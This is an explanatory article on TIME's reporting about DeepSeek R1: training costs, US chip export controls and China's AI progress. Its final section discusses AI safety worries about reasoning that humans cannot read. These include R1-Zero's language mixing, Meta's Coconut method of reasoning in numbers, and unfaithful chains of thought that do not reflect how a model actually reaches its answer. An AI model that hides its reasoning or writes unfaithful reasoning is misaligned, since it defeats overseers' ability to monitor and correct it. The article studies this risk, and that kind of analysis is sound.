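# TIME's coverage of DeepSeek and the US-China AI race

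## What was the DeepSeek shock, and how did TIME first report it?

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. Liang Wenfeng, the head of a hedge fund called High-Flyer, founded it in 2023. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a language model that came close to the best American models on tests of mathematics and programming, at a small fraction of their price. One week later US technology shares fell sharply, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost more market value in a day than any company had before. The American news magazine TIME had written about DeepSeek before the shares fell, and over the following days it published a run of articles on the company, its chips and the US-China rivalry.

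A language model learns from a very large body of text to continue a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Inference means running the finished model to answer users. Both require computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Nvidia designs the leading ones. Since October 2022, US export controls have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone can download the parameters and run them. TIME's articles usually call this "open source".

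DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024. R1, a reasoning model built on V3, works through a problem in written steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this type of model in September 2024 with o1. In *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*, a discussion for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025) put R1 roughly level with o1, which meant DeepSeek was about four months behind OpenAI.

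### From a hedge fund to the top of the App Store

High-Flyer used AI to trade, and it was buying chips long before DeepSeek existed. Liang told an interviewer in 2023 that the fund grew from one graphics processor, the type of chip most AI runs on, to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. It also spent roughly $180 million on two data centres, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. Only four other companies in China owned so many chips at the time, all of them large technology firms. DeepSeek itself looked small on paper, with registered capital of 10 million yuan ($1.4 million), according to *What is China's DeepSeek* (Rai and Purnell, 2025). Liang described most of its top researchers as fresh graduates of Chinese universities.

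DeepSeek was already known before it released R1 on 20 January 2025. Twelve days earlier, TIME's Harry Booth (2025) described a run of strong Chinese models in *How China Is Advancing in AI Despite U.S. Chip Restrictions*. DeepSeek had shown a preview of R1 in November, and its V3 model was competitive with the best closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading American developer. Booth also noted that V3 had needed surprisingly little compute. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had said in May 2024 that America was two to three years ahead, but in November he told a Harvard audience that China's progress was "shocking to me". Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, was more measured. He told Booth that Chinese developers might now match the best open American models, but that those models trailed the top closed ones by roughly a year.

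Investors took a week to react to R1, and about a month to react to the news that DeepSeek could train a strong model cheaply. Much of the change in between was probably growth in DeepSeek's audience. Rai and Purnell reported that users had downloaded DeepSeek's free app 1.6 million times by 25 January, and that it led the iPhone charts in six countries, including the United States. Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press (2025) reported in *What is DeepSeek* that it was the most downloaded free app on Apple's iPhone store on Monday 27 January.

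Nvidia's shares fell 17% that Monday, which erased $589 billion. That was the largest one-day loss of value for any company in history, according to the Reuters Institute's *What DeepSeek may mean for the future of journalism and generative AI*. Sellers reasoned that if a good model needed fewer and weaker chips, Nvidia would sell fewer of its best ones. Meta, which buys such chips, closed higher the same day. Prices partly recovered later in the week, Froman (2025) noted in *DeepSeek*, a round-up of reactions for the Council on Foreign Relations.

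### TIME's first explainer

TIME published its first explainer, *What to Know About DeepSeek*, while shares were still falling. In it, Billy Perrigo wrote that China was catching up with the United States despite American limits on chip sales. He said OpenAI's o1 Pro was still the most advanced model in the world, but that China was much closer to the frontier than people had thought and open models had "just about caught up" with closed ones.

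Perrigo wrote that R1 matched o1 on several measures of mathematics and reasoning, which was accurate but incomplete. In DeepSeek's own comparison, published in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, against 79.2% for o1. R1 also led by similarly small margins on a second mathematics test and one set of programming problems. But o1 did better on graduate-level science questions (75.7% to 71.5%) and much better on short factual ones (47.0% to 30.1%). DeepSeek took the o1 scores from OpenAI's reports because access to o1 from mainland China was difficult.

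Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist, called DeepSeek's advance "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that reached orbit before any American one. Perrigo quoted the phrase near the top of his article, just after reporting that some American researchers doubted DeepSeek's account of its spending and its chips. DeepSeek claimed to have used about 2,000 second-tier Nvidia chips. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, had told CNBC that DeepSeek really had 50,000 H100s, Nvidia's top chip on the market at the time, and could not admit it because of the export controls. Wang described this as "my understanding" and gave no evidence for it in the quotation.

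Most of the other people TIME quoted worked in finance or were close to Washington. A strategist at Pictet Asset Management expected pressure on profit margins. Jeremie Harris, who runs Gladstone AI, a firm that works closely with the US government, asked what DeepSeek might do once the Chinese Communist Party gave it all the chips it wanted. The only Chinese sources quoted were Liang, in remarks from 2024, and a line from DeepSeek's own paper. TIME also asked R1 about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, and the model declined to answer.

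Perrigo ended the article by quoting Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. Brundage expected China to have its own superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, "no more than a year later than the US", unless something like a war intervened. His point was that even a clear American lead would make little difference if it lasted only a year. Anyone who did not want a war therefore needed "a vision for navigating multipolar AI outcomes". Perrigo had similarly concluded, just before this, that the world might be heading for many competing centres of AI power. Both views fit poorly with the question at the top of the article, which treats AI as a race that one country leads and the other might win.

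TIME's other articles that month approached the event from several sides:

- **8 January:** Harry Booth on China's progress under the chip restrictions.
- **28 January:** Philip Elliott (2025), *Future of DeepSeek, Like TikTok, May Come Down to Trump's Whims*, in the magazine's politics newsletter.
- **Later that week:** a TIME article on DeepSeek, privacy and national security.
- **Later that week:** TIME's *Is the DeepSeek Panic Overblown?*, which put popular claims about the company to researchers.

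Perrigo wrote about R1 again in the 24 February print issue. *DeepSeek's hidden warning for AI safety* (2025) explains why the way DeepSeek trained the model worried researchers.

### Where the $6 million came from

Perrigo's explainer gave R1 "a supposed cost of just $6 million to train". DeepSeek had published that figure in December for a different model, V3, in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek added up the hours that each chip spent on the final training run and multiplied the total by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market as a weaker version of the H100.

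| Stage | H800 GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer inputs | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creation of training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
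| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The GPU hours for V3 are consistent with the other figures in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens at 180,000 GPU hours per trillion, for a total of 2,664,000 hours, or about 54 days on a cluster of 2,048 chips.

Several design choices kept the hours down. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, because it consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and are faster to process than longer formats. It scheduled the work so that chips kept computing while data moved between them.

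DeepSeek described the cluster as its own, so $5.576 million is roughly what it would have cost to rent the same hours. At a rate of $3, the total would have been $8.4 million. DeepSeek explicitly said the figure excluded all earlier research and all trial experiments on the design and the data. Sheehan and Winter-Levy added that any such figure also omits the data centres, the purchase of the chips and the salaries of a large technical staff. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen called it unfair to compare $5 million for DeepSeek with hundreds of millions for American firms.

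TIME's first explainer had made a more lopsided comparison than that. It compared the $6 million for one training run with years of company-wide investment, the "tens of billions of dollars" that OpenAI and its backer Microsoft had put in. Later in the week, TIME's article on national security again attributed the figure to R1 and went further, saying that DeepSeek itself claimed to have trained R1 for $6 million. *Is the DeepSeek Panic Overblown?* correctly stated that DeepSeek had reported the figure in December, for V3.

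DeepSeek first published a cost for R1 in September 2025, in a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* in the journal *Nature*. Training R1-Zero took 512 H800s about 198 hours, and R1 took the same chips about 80 hours more. Including the cost of the training examples, the total was $294,000 at the same assumed rental price. On its own, this figure understates the cost of building R1, because R1 starts from V3's trained parameters. Together, the two models cost about $5.87 million. TIME's first figure was therefore close to right for the whole chain of final runs, but only by luck, since it was based on a document about V3 and DeepSeek had not yet published a cost for R1. The $5.87 million total also leaves out some costs, including those of trial runs on a smaller model with older chips before R1.

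### Was it a breakthrough in cost?

*Is the DeepSeek Panic Overblown?* compared V3's training cost with those of two American models. OpenAI had spent more than $100 million to train GPT-4, and Anthropic had spent a "few tens of millions" on a recent version of Claude. V3's figure is about one eighteenth of GPT-4's and perhaps one fifth of Claude's, if "few tens" means about thirty.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used this to argue that little had changed. Developers find cheaper ways to reach a given level of ability every year, so a later model ought to cost less than the ones it matches. In an essay quoted by TIME, he called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". The difference was that a Chinese company had got there first. Amodei had an obvious interest in calming investors, since Anthropic sells models that compete with DeepSeek's. But Heim, who does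 not work for an AI developer, told TIME much the same, and Anthropic's own training cost supports the argument better than GPT-4's does.

TIME then raised the possibility that DeepSeek was "not being entirely honest" about its expenses, and pointed to the rumoured 50,000 chips, worth around $1 billion. Even if the rumour were true, it would not contradict the V3 figure, because a company can own $1 billion of hardware and still complete one training run on hardware that would cost under $6 million to rent. It is unclear how much research came before that run, and DeepSeek had said openly that its figure excluded this research.

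The price to users was easier to check than any of this, because anyone could pay it. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 for R1. o1 therefore cost about 27 times as much, which both TIME articles rounded to 30. The price of an answer also depends on the length of the model's chain of thought, because a longer one uses more tokens.

Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists warned TIME's readers against concluding much from the price, because DeepSeek might be seeking attention and "making a loss on inference". It may have been, but there was also an engineering reason for a low price. V3 and R1 compress the data a model must hold in memory while it writes, which makes each answer cheaper to produce. Since R1 is open-weight, other companies could run it on their own chips and measure what inference cost them.

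Cheap inference doesn't necessarily hurt a chipmaker either. As shares fell, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, posted a link to an article on the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that people burned more coal once engines used it more efficiently. Stephenson expected demand for Nvidia's chips to grow in the same way, and several experts told TIME that the market had misread the news. Microsoft was among the largest buyers of those chips and had its own spending plans to defend.

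## Did DeepSeek show that US chip export controls had failed?

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, which Nvidia had sold to Chinese customers legally. Its success is therefore good evidence that the first version of the US export controls failed, as American officials had known for about two years, but much weaker evidence about the stricter rules that followed. Those rules had been in force for only fourteen months when DeepSeek released V3, and DeepSeek already had its chips.

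### How the H800 got through

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), which runs the controls, issued the first set on 7 October 2022. They blocked chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of the links between chips. Link speed matters because a large model trains on thousands of chips at once, which constantly pass partial results to one another, and a chip that is waiting for data does no work.

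The controls covered only chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia needed to lower only one. Officials had foreseen this but assumed that a new chip would take years to develop, according to government sources whom Gregory Allen interviewed for his CSIS study. They expected Chinese buyers to make do with the V100, a design from 2017. They did not know that Nvidia builds its chips with tiny electrical fuses, which it can blow after manufacture to switch off a faulty part. Nvidia blew fuses on its A100, then the leading AI chip, to slow the links without reducing its processing power, and sold the result to China as the A800. The H800, a version of the newer H100, needed only minor redesign.

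Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022. It banned the A800 and H800 in October 2023. In the year between, Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion, though that figure includes some chips of little use for AI. TIME reported that Chinese companies had stockpiled "thousands" of H800s before the ban took effect. That count is probably too low for the whole country, since DeepSeek used 2,048 for V3 alone.

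### What TIME reported before the shock

Booth covered much of this history on 8 January 2025, so TIME's readers had the main qualification before the panic. He also explained why Washington had chosen to restrict chips. AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Data is available on the internet and researchers publish their methods, but chips are physical goods that few companies can make and that a government can stop at the border. Nvidia and AMD design almost all the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

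Booth then described how Chinese developers got around the rules. DeepSeek had assembled 10,000 A100s a year before the controls began. Other companies reportedly bought banned chips through shell companies abroad or rented them from foreign cloud providers. According to research by Ritwik Gupta, who advises a Pentagon technology unit, Tencent trained a strong open model on H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell to China after 2023.

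Gupta wanted the United States to "stop playing whack-a-mole" with chips and focus on preventing China from developing military AI, which he said often needs less compute. Booth did not report how Gupta would do this, and chip controls have the least effect on systems that need few chips. Gupta did think restrictions on chipmaking equipment, such as ASML's machines, had worked.

Lennart Heim of RAND objected to the "binary of export controls working or not working". He said that for a year China had been able to buy chips that were "basically as good", and that new chips take time to reach developers' data centres. He expected the controls to reduce how many chips China could get, and to matter more as models needed more chips.

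About three weeks later, *Is the DeepSeek Panic Overblown?* addressed the claim that DeepSeek had shown the controls weren't working. TIME quoted Heim again, along with Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, another of Booth's sources. The two articles agree, but they rely on the same people. Singer said that with more compute "we would expect even more breakthroughs" from China. Heim added that a shortage of chips also limits how widely a company can offer its models. If AI systems come to do people's jobs, a country's supply of compute will determine how many of those systems it can run.

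### Would China have done better with more chips?

TIME quoted nobody in that article who thought the controls had backfired. John Villasenor argued that they had in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published that week. He said that limited compute had forced Chinese engineers to economise, and that they had found efficient methods that American engineers, who had plenty of compute and little reason to economise, had not looked for. Villasenor considered it inevitable that China would make leading chips of its own, and argued that it would then have both the chips and the efficient methods. Brookings receives donations from Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, all of which have a stake in AI regulation, though it says that donors do not influence its authors.

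This view has some technical support. In Froman's round-up, Sebastian Elbaum pointed out that DeepSeek's engineers used low-level programming to get around limited bandwidth. Their work would have been easier with Nvidia's best hardware.

Heim and his colleague Ashley Lin replied in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). They wrote that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months over the previous twelve years. That makes eighteen halvings, or a 262,000-fold reduction, and the trend began long before anyone restricted China's access to chips. American companies also try to get more out of the chips they have. If scarcity led to better research, startups with little compute would be ahead of companies that had spent more than $500 million on chips. Scarcity also directly hinders research, because researchers must run many failed experiments to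 find a method that works.

Allen thought it "entirely possible" that China would have been ahead by 2025 without the controls. Before 2022, leading Chinese companies were producing more AI patents than American ones and spending nearly as much on data centres. He also pointed out that Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so every chip it sold to China would have meant one fewer for another customer, usually an American one.

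A defender of the controls could make this kind of argument about any Chinese success, however large, so DeepSeek's own experience is better evidence. Liang Wenfeng, its founder, said in July 2024 that money had never been the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He has also said that the restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. When DeepSeek's app became popular in January 2025, the company had to limit new registrations. It blamed a cyberattack, but Allen thought it far more likely that DeepSeek had too few chips to serve everyone.

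Villasenor may well be right about why DeepSeek worked so hard on particular kinds of efficiency, but that doesn't mean China was better off with fewer chips. Liang evidently didn't think it was.

### Did DeepSeek have 50,000 H100s?

If DeepSeek had secretly used a large stock of banned chips, its results would reflect smuggling more than efficiency. The suspicion that it had done so came mainly from Alexandr Wang's claim that it had about 50,000 H100s. Wang was hardly neutral. Fortune (2025) noted that he had described AI as a war that the United States must win.

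A few days later the consulting firm SemiAnalysis published an estimate with the same total but a different mix of chips. As Allen told Congress, it counted 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20:

| Chip | SemiAnalysis estimate | Could Nvidia sell it to China? |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | Never |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, when SemiAnalysis made its estimate |

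By these figures, Wang had the total right but overstated the number of H100s fivefold, and DeepSeek could have bought four-fifths of the chips legally. SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous industry sources, so even the figure of 10,000 H100s is uncertain. It is plausible, though, because Allen's own sources told him that smugglers were moving H100s into China on a large scale by early 2024.

DeepSeek would have had a good reason to hide any use of H100s, but V3's design supports its claim that it trained the model on H800s. The analyst Ben Thompson observed that many of DeepSeek's techniques make most sense on chips with slow connections between them, the H800's main weakness. DeepSeek could still have used H100s for other work, and some Chinese media reported that it had trained R1 on them. The company says it used H800s for R1 as well.

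TIME wrote in one article that the rumoured stock would have cost "billions", and in another that it would have cost about $1 billion. SemiAnalysis put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at $1.63 billion, including 10,000 older A100s, so the lower figure was nearer.

### From shrinking lead to "caught up"

A year after the shock, TIME published Charlie Campbell's *How China Caught Up on AI—and May Now Win the Future* (2026). Booth had written about a shrinking American lead in models, with chips as the main remaining advantage. Campbell was more interested in who would put AI to use. Beijing wanted AI in 90% of the economy by 2030. Baidu's robotaxis were giving 250,000 rides a week, about as many as Waymo's. Airbnb had dropped ChatGPT for a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which Airbnb's chief executive called "fast and cheap".

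Campbell's article is more cautious than its headline. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, told him that China was still "a few years" behind on chips but catching up fast on models. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thought the United States was very well positioned to spread AI through its economy, and expected "a diffusion marathon". Campbell mostly interviewed the heads of Chinese companies. They were a useful change from the American sources of January 2025, but they had products to promote.

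If widespread use does decide the contest, Heim's point about deployment becomes more important, because serving a whole economy takes a great many chips. Campbell wrote that Huawei's Ascend 910C had about 76% of the processing power of Nvidia's H200 and two-thirds of its memory bandwidth, but he did not say how many Huawei could make.

### Washington relents and Beijing refuses

By then the United States had loosened the rules that Booth's sources were arguing about.

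| Date | US decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Nvidia stops H20 sales to China |
| July 2025 | Promises to grant H20 licences | Nvidia prepares to resume sales |
| December 2025 | Trump says he will allow H200 sales | Beijing blocks imports |
| January 2026 | Begins case-by-case review of H200 licences | Nvidia makes some sales, then stops |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote access to chips abroad | Foreign data centres need new licences |

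Lin and Heim had called for limits on the H20 in February 2025. The chip is 6.7 times slower than the H100 at computation, but its high memory bandwidth makes it well suited to inference. The administration later imposed such limits for about three months.

The H200 decision was a bigger concession, because the H200 is an improved H100. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with a review of each licence application. Exporters may ship China at most half as many of each chip as they have shipped to American customers, and a US laboratory must test a sample of every batch. A CFR analysis warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

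Sales fell far short of that. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. By November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to the Reuters story *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China, but gave no reason.

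Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres abroad, a route Booth had mentioned in January 2025. By 2026, China was using foreign cloud capacity equal to about one million H100s, according to South China Morning Post figures in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot relied on such data centres to train its Kimi K3 model.

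The US government acted against the practice on 16 November with a new rule. ABC News reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) that the rule requires overseas data centres serving Chinese companies to identify their users, and adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Existing data centres have 90 days to comply.

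As of December 2026, Nvidia may sell H200s to China with a licence but is not shipping any, and the most advanced chips remain off limits. In May, the US government clarified that Chinese-owned companies need a licence even when they operate abroad, according to Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight.

### A wide gap in chips and a narrow one in models

China remains far behind in computing power. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is among China's largest AI data centres. The site has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), from the same research group, puts the site at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, which implies almost 1.2 million for Colossus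 2. Comparing two sites can mislead, but the gap in total production is also large. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimated that Nvidia would produce about 25 times as much compute as Huawei.

They attributed much of the difference to export controls, which limit Huawei's access to manufacturing equipment and fast memory. This is the best evidence that the controls have worked, and it concerns the parts of the supply chain that Gupta singled out in Booth's article. Enforcement has been poor even there. TSMC made at least hundreds of thousands of restricted AI chip dies for Huawei before the United States closed the loophole in January 2025.

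DeepSeek now also uses Huawei's chips. TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026) that, according to DeepSeek, the Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. That eases the shortage Heim had predicted for deployment. Training is harder to move to Chinese chips, and Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for it where they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. The delivery company Meituan nevertheless says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

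The gap between the best models is much smaller. In October 2026, DeepSeek researchers estimated it at about three to six months, according to a report in The Information that Michael Parekh (2026) summarised in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. R1 had trailed OpenAI's o1 by about four months. So after nearly two more years of controls, Chinese developers were about as close as before.

They had help from American technology, though. Besides renting Nvidia chips, they trained their models on the output of American models, a technique called distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic began policing distillation much more aggressively in September 2026. The DeepSeek researchers thought the gap could widen to nine months if distillation became impossible. A wider gap in 2027 would be some evidence that the remote-access rule works, but it would be hard to tell how much of the change came from the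 campaign against distillation.

### Why chip demand did not fall

Investors who sold Nvidia shares in January 2025 expected efficient models to reduce demand for chips. Whether they do depends on how much more people use AI when it gets cheaper. If a new method halves the chips needed for each task and customers run one and a half times as many tasks, total demand for chips falls by a quarter. If customers run three times as many, demand rises by half. An increase in demand caused by greater efficiency is known as the Jevons paradox, which Nadella had invoked as shares fell.

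Demand for AI chips did grow. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, double that of a year earlier, and about 93% of it came from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Licensed data-centre chips for China brought in only $2.4 billion, or about 2% of the total.

Those sales don't prove that cheaper AI caused the growth, because American companies were already building much larger data centres before R1. Allen found a more direct sign in the price of renting an H100 on Amazon's cloud, which jumped in the weeks after R1's release as customers looked for chips to run DeepSeek's models.

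## Why did the way R1 was trained worry AI safety researchers?

Most early coverage of R1 was about chips and money. In a late January 2025 article, which TIME later printed as *DeepSeek's hidden warning for AI safety*, Perrigo wrote about a detail in DeepSeek's technical paper. An early version of R1 had switched between English and Chinese while solving problems, and it did worse when DeepSeek made it keep to one language.

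Perrigo wrote that safety teams can read a model's chain of thought for signs of dangerous behaviour. DeepSeek had rewarded its model for correct answers, whether or not anyone could follow the reasoning. Perrigo argued that if developers keep training models this way, and unreadable reasoning gives better answers, models may end up reasoning in a form that nobody can check. Perrigo added that the language switching was not alarming by itself.

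DeepSeek's paper clearly supports the claim that the training did not reward readability, but offers much less support for the claim that readability reduces performance.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

R1-Zero, the early version of R1, learned by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error with a numerical score. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek gave it problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a simple program could check the answer, and had it write 16 attempts at each. An attempt earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the working between the right markers. DeepSeek deliberately didn't grade the working itself, because its researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

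The training method compares each attempt with the others at the same question:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the model more likely to write that kind of answer again, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the model writes four answers, which earn correctness rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If all four answers also earn the format reward, the advantages stay the same.

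If the model worked out the first answer in English and the fourth in a mixture of English and Chinese, both answers would get +1, so the training would encourage both ways of reasoning equally.

The method raised R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. The model's answers also became longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common.

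DeepSeek attributed the language mixing to ordinary features of how R1-Zero was trained. It started from V3's base model, which was trained mostly on Chinese and English text, and nothing in the reward discouraged switching between the two. A bilingual reader could presumably follow much of the reasoning, though DeepSeek also complained that it was generally hard to read. The mixed text was still far from the "non-human languages" that Perrigo's article raised as a possibility.

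### What readable reasoning cost

For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. In the example above, suppose the mixed answer is 80% English and the other three are entirely English. The rewards become 2, 1, 1 and 1.8, and the advantages are about +1.21, −0.99, −0.99 and +0.77. Training still encourages the correct mixed-language answer, but less than the correct English one.

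TIME overstated things a little when it wrote that researchers "forced" the model to stick to one language. More importantly, it reported that the model's ability to solve the same problems would then "diminish", whereas DeepSeek called the loss "slight". Details that DeepSeek appears to have added in a later revision make the loss look even smaller. DeepSeek tested the reward for sticking to one language on a model with only 7 billion parameters. The model's mathematics scores stayed about the same, and its programming scores fell slightly. That drop doesn't show that mixing languages is better for reasoning, since adding any second goal to the training could slightly reduce performance.

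But the same experiment supports Perrigo on another point. Without the language reward, the small model mixed languages more and more as training went on.

DeepSeek also published scores for each stage of R1's development. It built R1 and R1-Zero separately from the same base model, and first trained R1 on a small set of readable examples.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after readable examples | R1 after first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
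|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |

R1 ended up ahead of R1-Zero on the AIME and on programming, but it never caught up on the Chinese olympiad or the science questions. The nine-point gap on the olympiad is probably the best evidence in the paper for Perrigo's worry, but it is weak evidence because the two models' training differed in many other ways. DeepSeek thought R1-Zero's raw reasoning might have potential that "extends beyond the limitations of current human priors".

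### Did R1 teach itself to reason?

TIME's first explainer said that DeepSeek let R1 develop its reasoning "essentially from scratch", and that R1 "wasn't 'pretrained' on human-labeled data in the same way" as other leading models. The first statement is roughly true of R1-Zero, which was not trained on worked examples between pretraining and reinforcement learning. But R1-Zero started from a model pretrained on trillions of tokens of web pages and books, including a lot of mathematics and code. Some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The second statement confuses two stages of training, because developers generally pretrain language models on ordinary text and use human labels afterwards.

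R1 had much more help, as *DeepSeek-R1* explains:

1. DeepSeek collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions. Human annotators and V3 rewrote the reasoning in a conversational style, and DeepSeek trained the base model on the results.
2. It applied reinforcement learning, with the language reward.
3. It trained the base model on about 800,000 examples, of which roughly 600,000 involved reasoning. It had removed chains of thought in mixed languages.
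4. It applied reinforcement learning again, this time also rewarding helpful and harmless answers.

The explainer also quoted DeepSeek's line, written about R1-Zero, about giving the model "the right incentives" instead of teaching it how to solve problems.

This matters for the safety argument because R1, the model the public used, moved back towards readable reasoning. DeepSeek made that change mainly because users liked it. Their preference offers some protection against Perrigo's scenario, but not much, since a company could give users a readable summary and leave the reasoning itself unreadable.

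### Meta's model that reasons in numbers

Perrigo's second piece of evidence was a Meta model that could reason without words, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) described in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. A language model normally turns its internal state, a long list of numbers, into a token, then reads that token back in before producing the next one. Their method, Coconut, skips the token and feeds the numbers straight back in. They called each list a "continuous thought".

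They trained GPT-2, a small, old model, first on ordinary written reasoning and then on examples in which continuous thoughts replaced more and more of the written steps. They also trained a version through the same stages but without continuous thoughts to replace the missing steps.

| Test | Answer only | Written reasoning | Coconut | Same stages, no continuous thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 16.5% | 42.9% | 34.1% | 21.6% |
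| ProntoQA (logic) | 93.8% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| ProsQA (logic that requires search) | 76.7% | 77.5% | 97.0% | 95.5% |

TIME correctly reported that Coconut scored higher on some logical reasoning tasks. It did not mention the mathematics test, on which Coconut scored almost nine points lower than written reasoning. On ProsQA, the only test with a large gain, the model without continuous thoughts did nearly as well as Coconut, so most of that gain seems to come from the staged training.

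The results may be mixed because the tasks require different things. In ProsQA, a model must find a path through a network of statements, many of which lead nowhere. Hao and colleagues found that a continuous thought can hold several possible next steps at once, so the model need not choose too early. A written step commits the model to one path, which *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes as risky if the model makes an early mistake but good for precise computation, which school mathematics needs.

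Perrigo called the numbers "completely opaque and inscrutable to human eyes". People can't read them directly, but Hao and colleagues partly decoded them. When they converted the first continuous thought in a mathematics problem back into tokens, the tokens often matched an intermediate result of the calculation. They used a very small model, and the method may not work as well in a large one.

Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI told TIME that DeepSeek and Meta had both shown that "human legibility imposes a tax" on performance. But DeepSeek measured only a slight loss, and in Meta's mathematics test the unreadable reasoning did worse. Harris's claim about the long run was stronger. He saw "no reason" for an AI's reasoning to look readable. Developers who select only for correct answers have no reason to expect readable reasoning, even if they often get it.

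Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research department at Anthropic, was more concerned with what developers would choose to do. He expected people to scale up this kind of work. He thought they would be giving up what looked like "an easy win" for safety, and could end up with models whose aims and values nobody could state with confidence. His warning doesn't depend on Coconut's scores, because a method that performs worse than written reasoning in a small model might perform better in a large one.

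The Meta researchers, by contrast, thought it would be ideal for models to reason without the constraints of language and translate their findings into words "only when necessary". They cited brain-imaging studies in which people's language areas stayed largely inactive during reasoning. But safety teams want to see how a model reached its findings, so a translation of the findings wouldn't replace a chain of thought. Meta did not respond when TIME asked whether the research could be dangerous.

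### Can anyone trust the written reasoning?

Readable reasoning is only useful if it reflects how the model reaches its answer. Perrigo raised this objection himself, comparing a model to a politician who defends a policy with a good-sounding reason that has little to do with the real one. Hao and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that a model may write out one line of reasoning and use another. Researchers call the written reasoning unfaithful when this happens.

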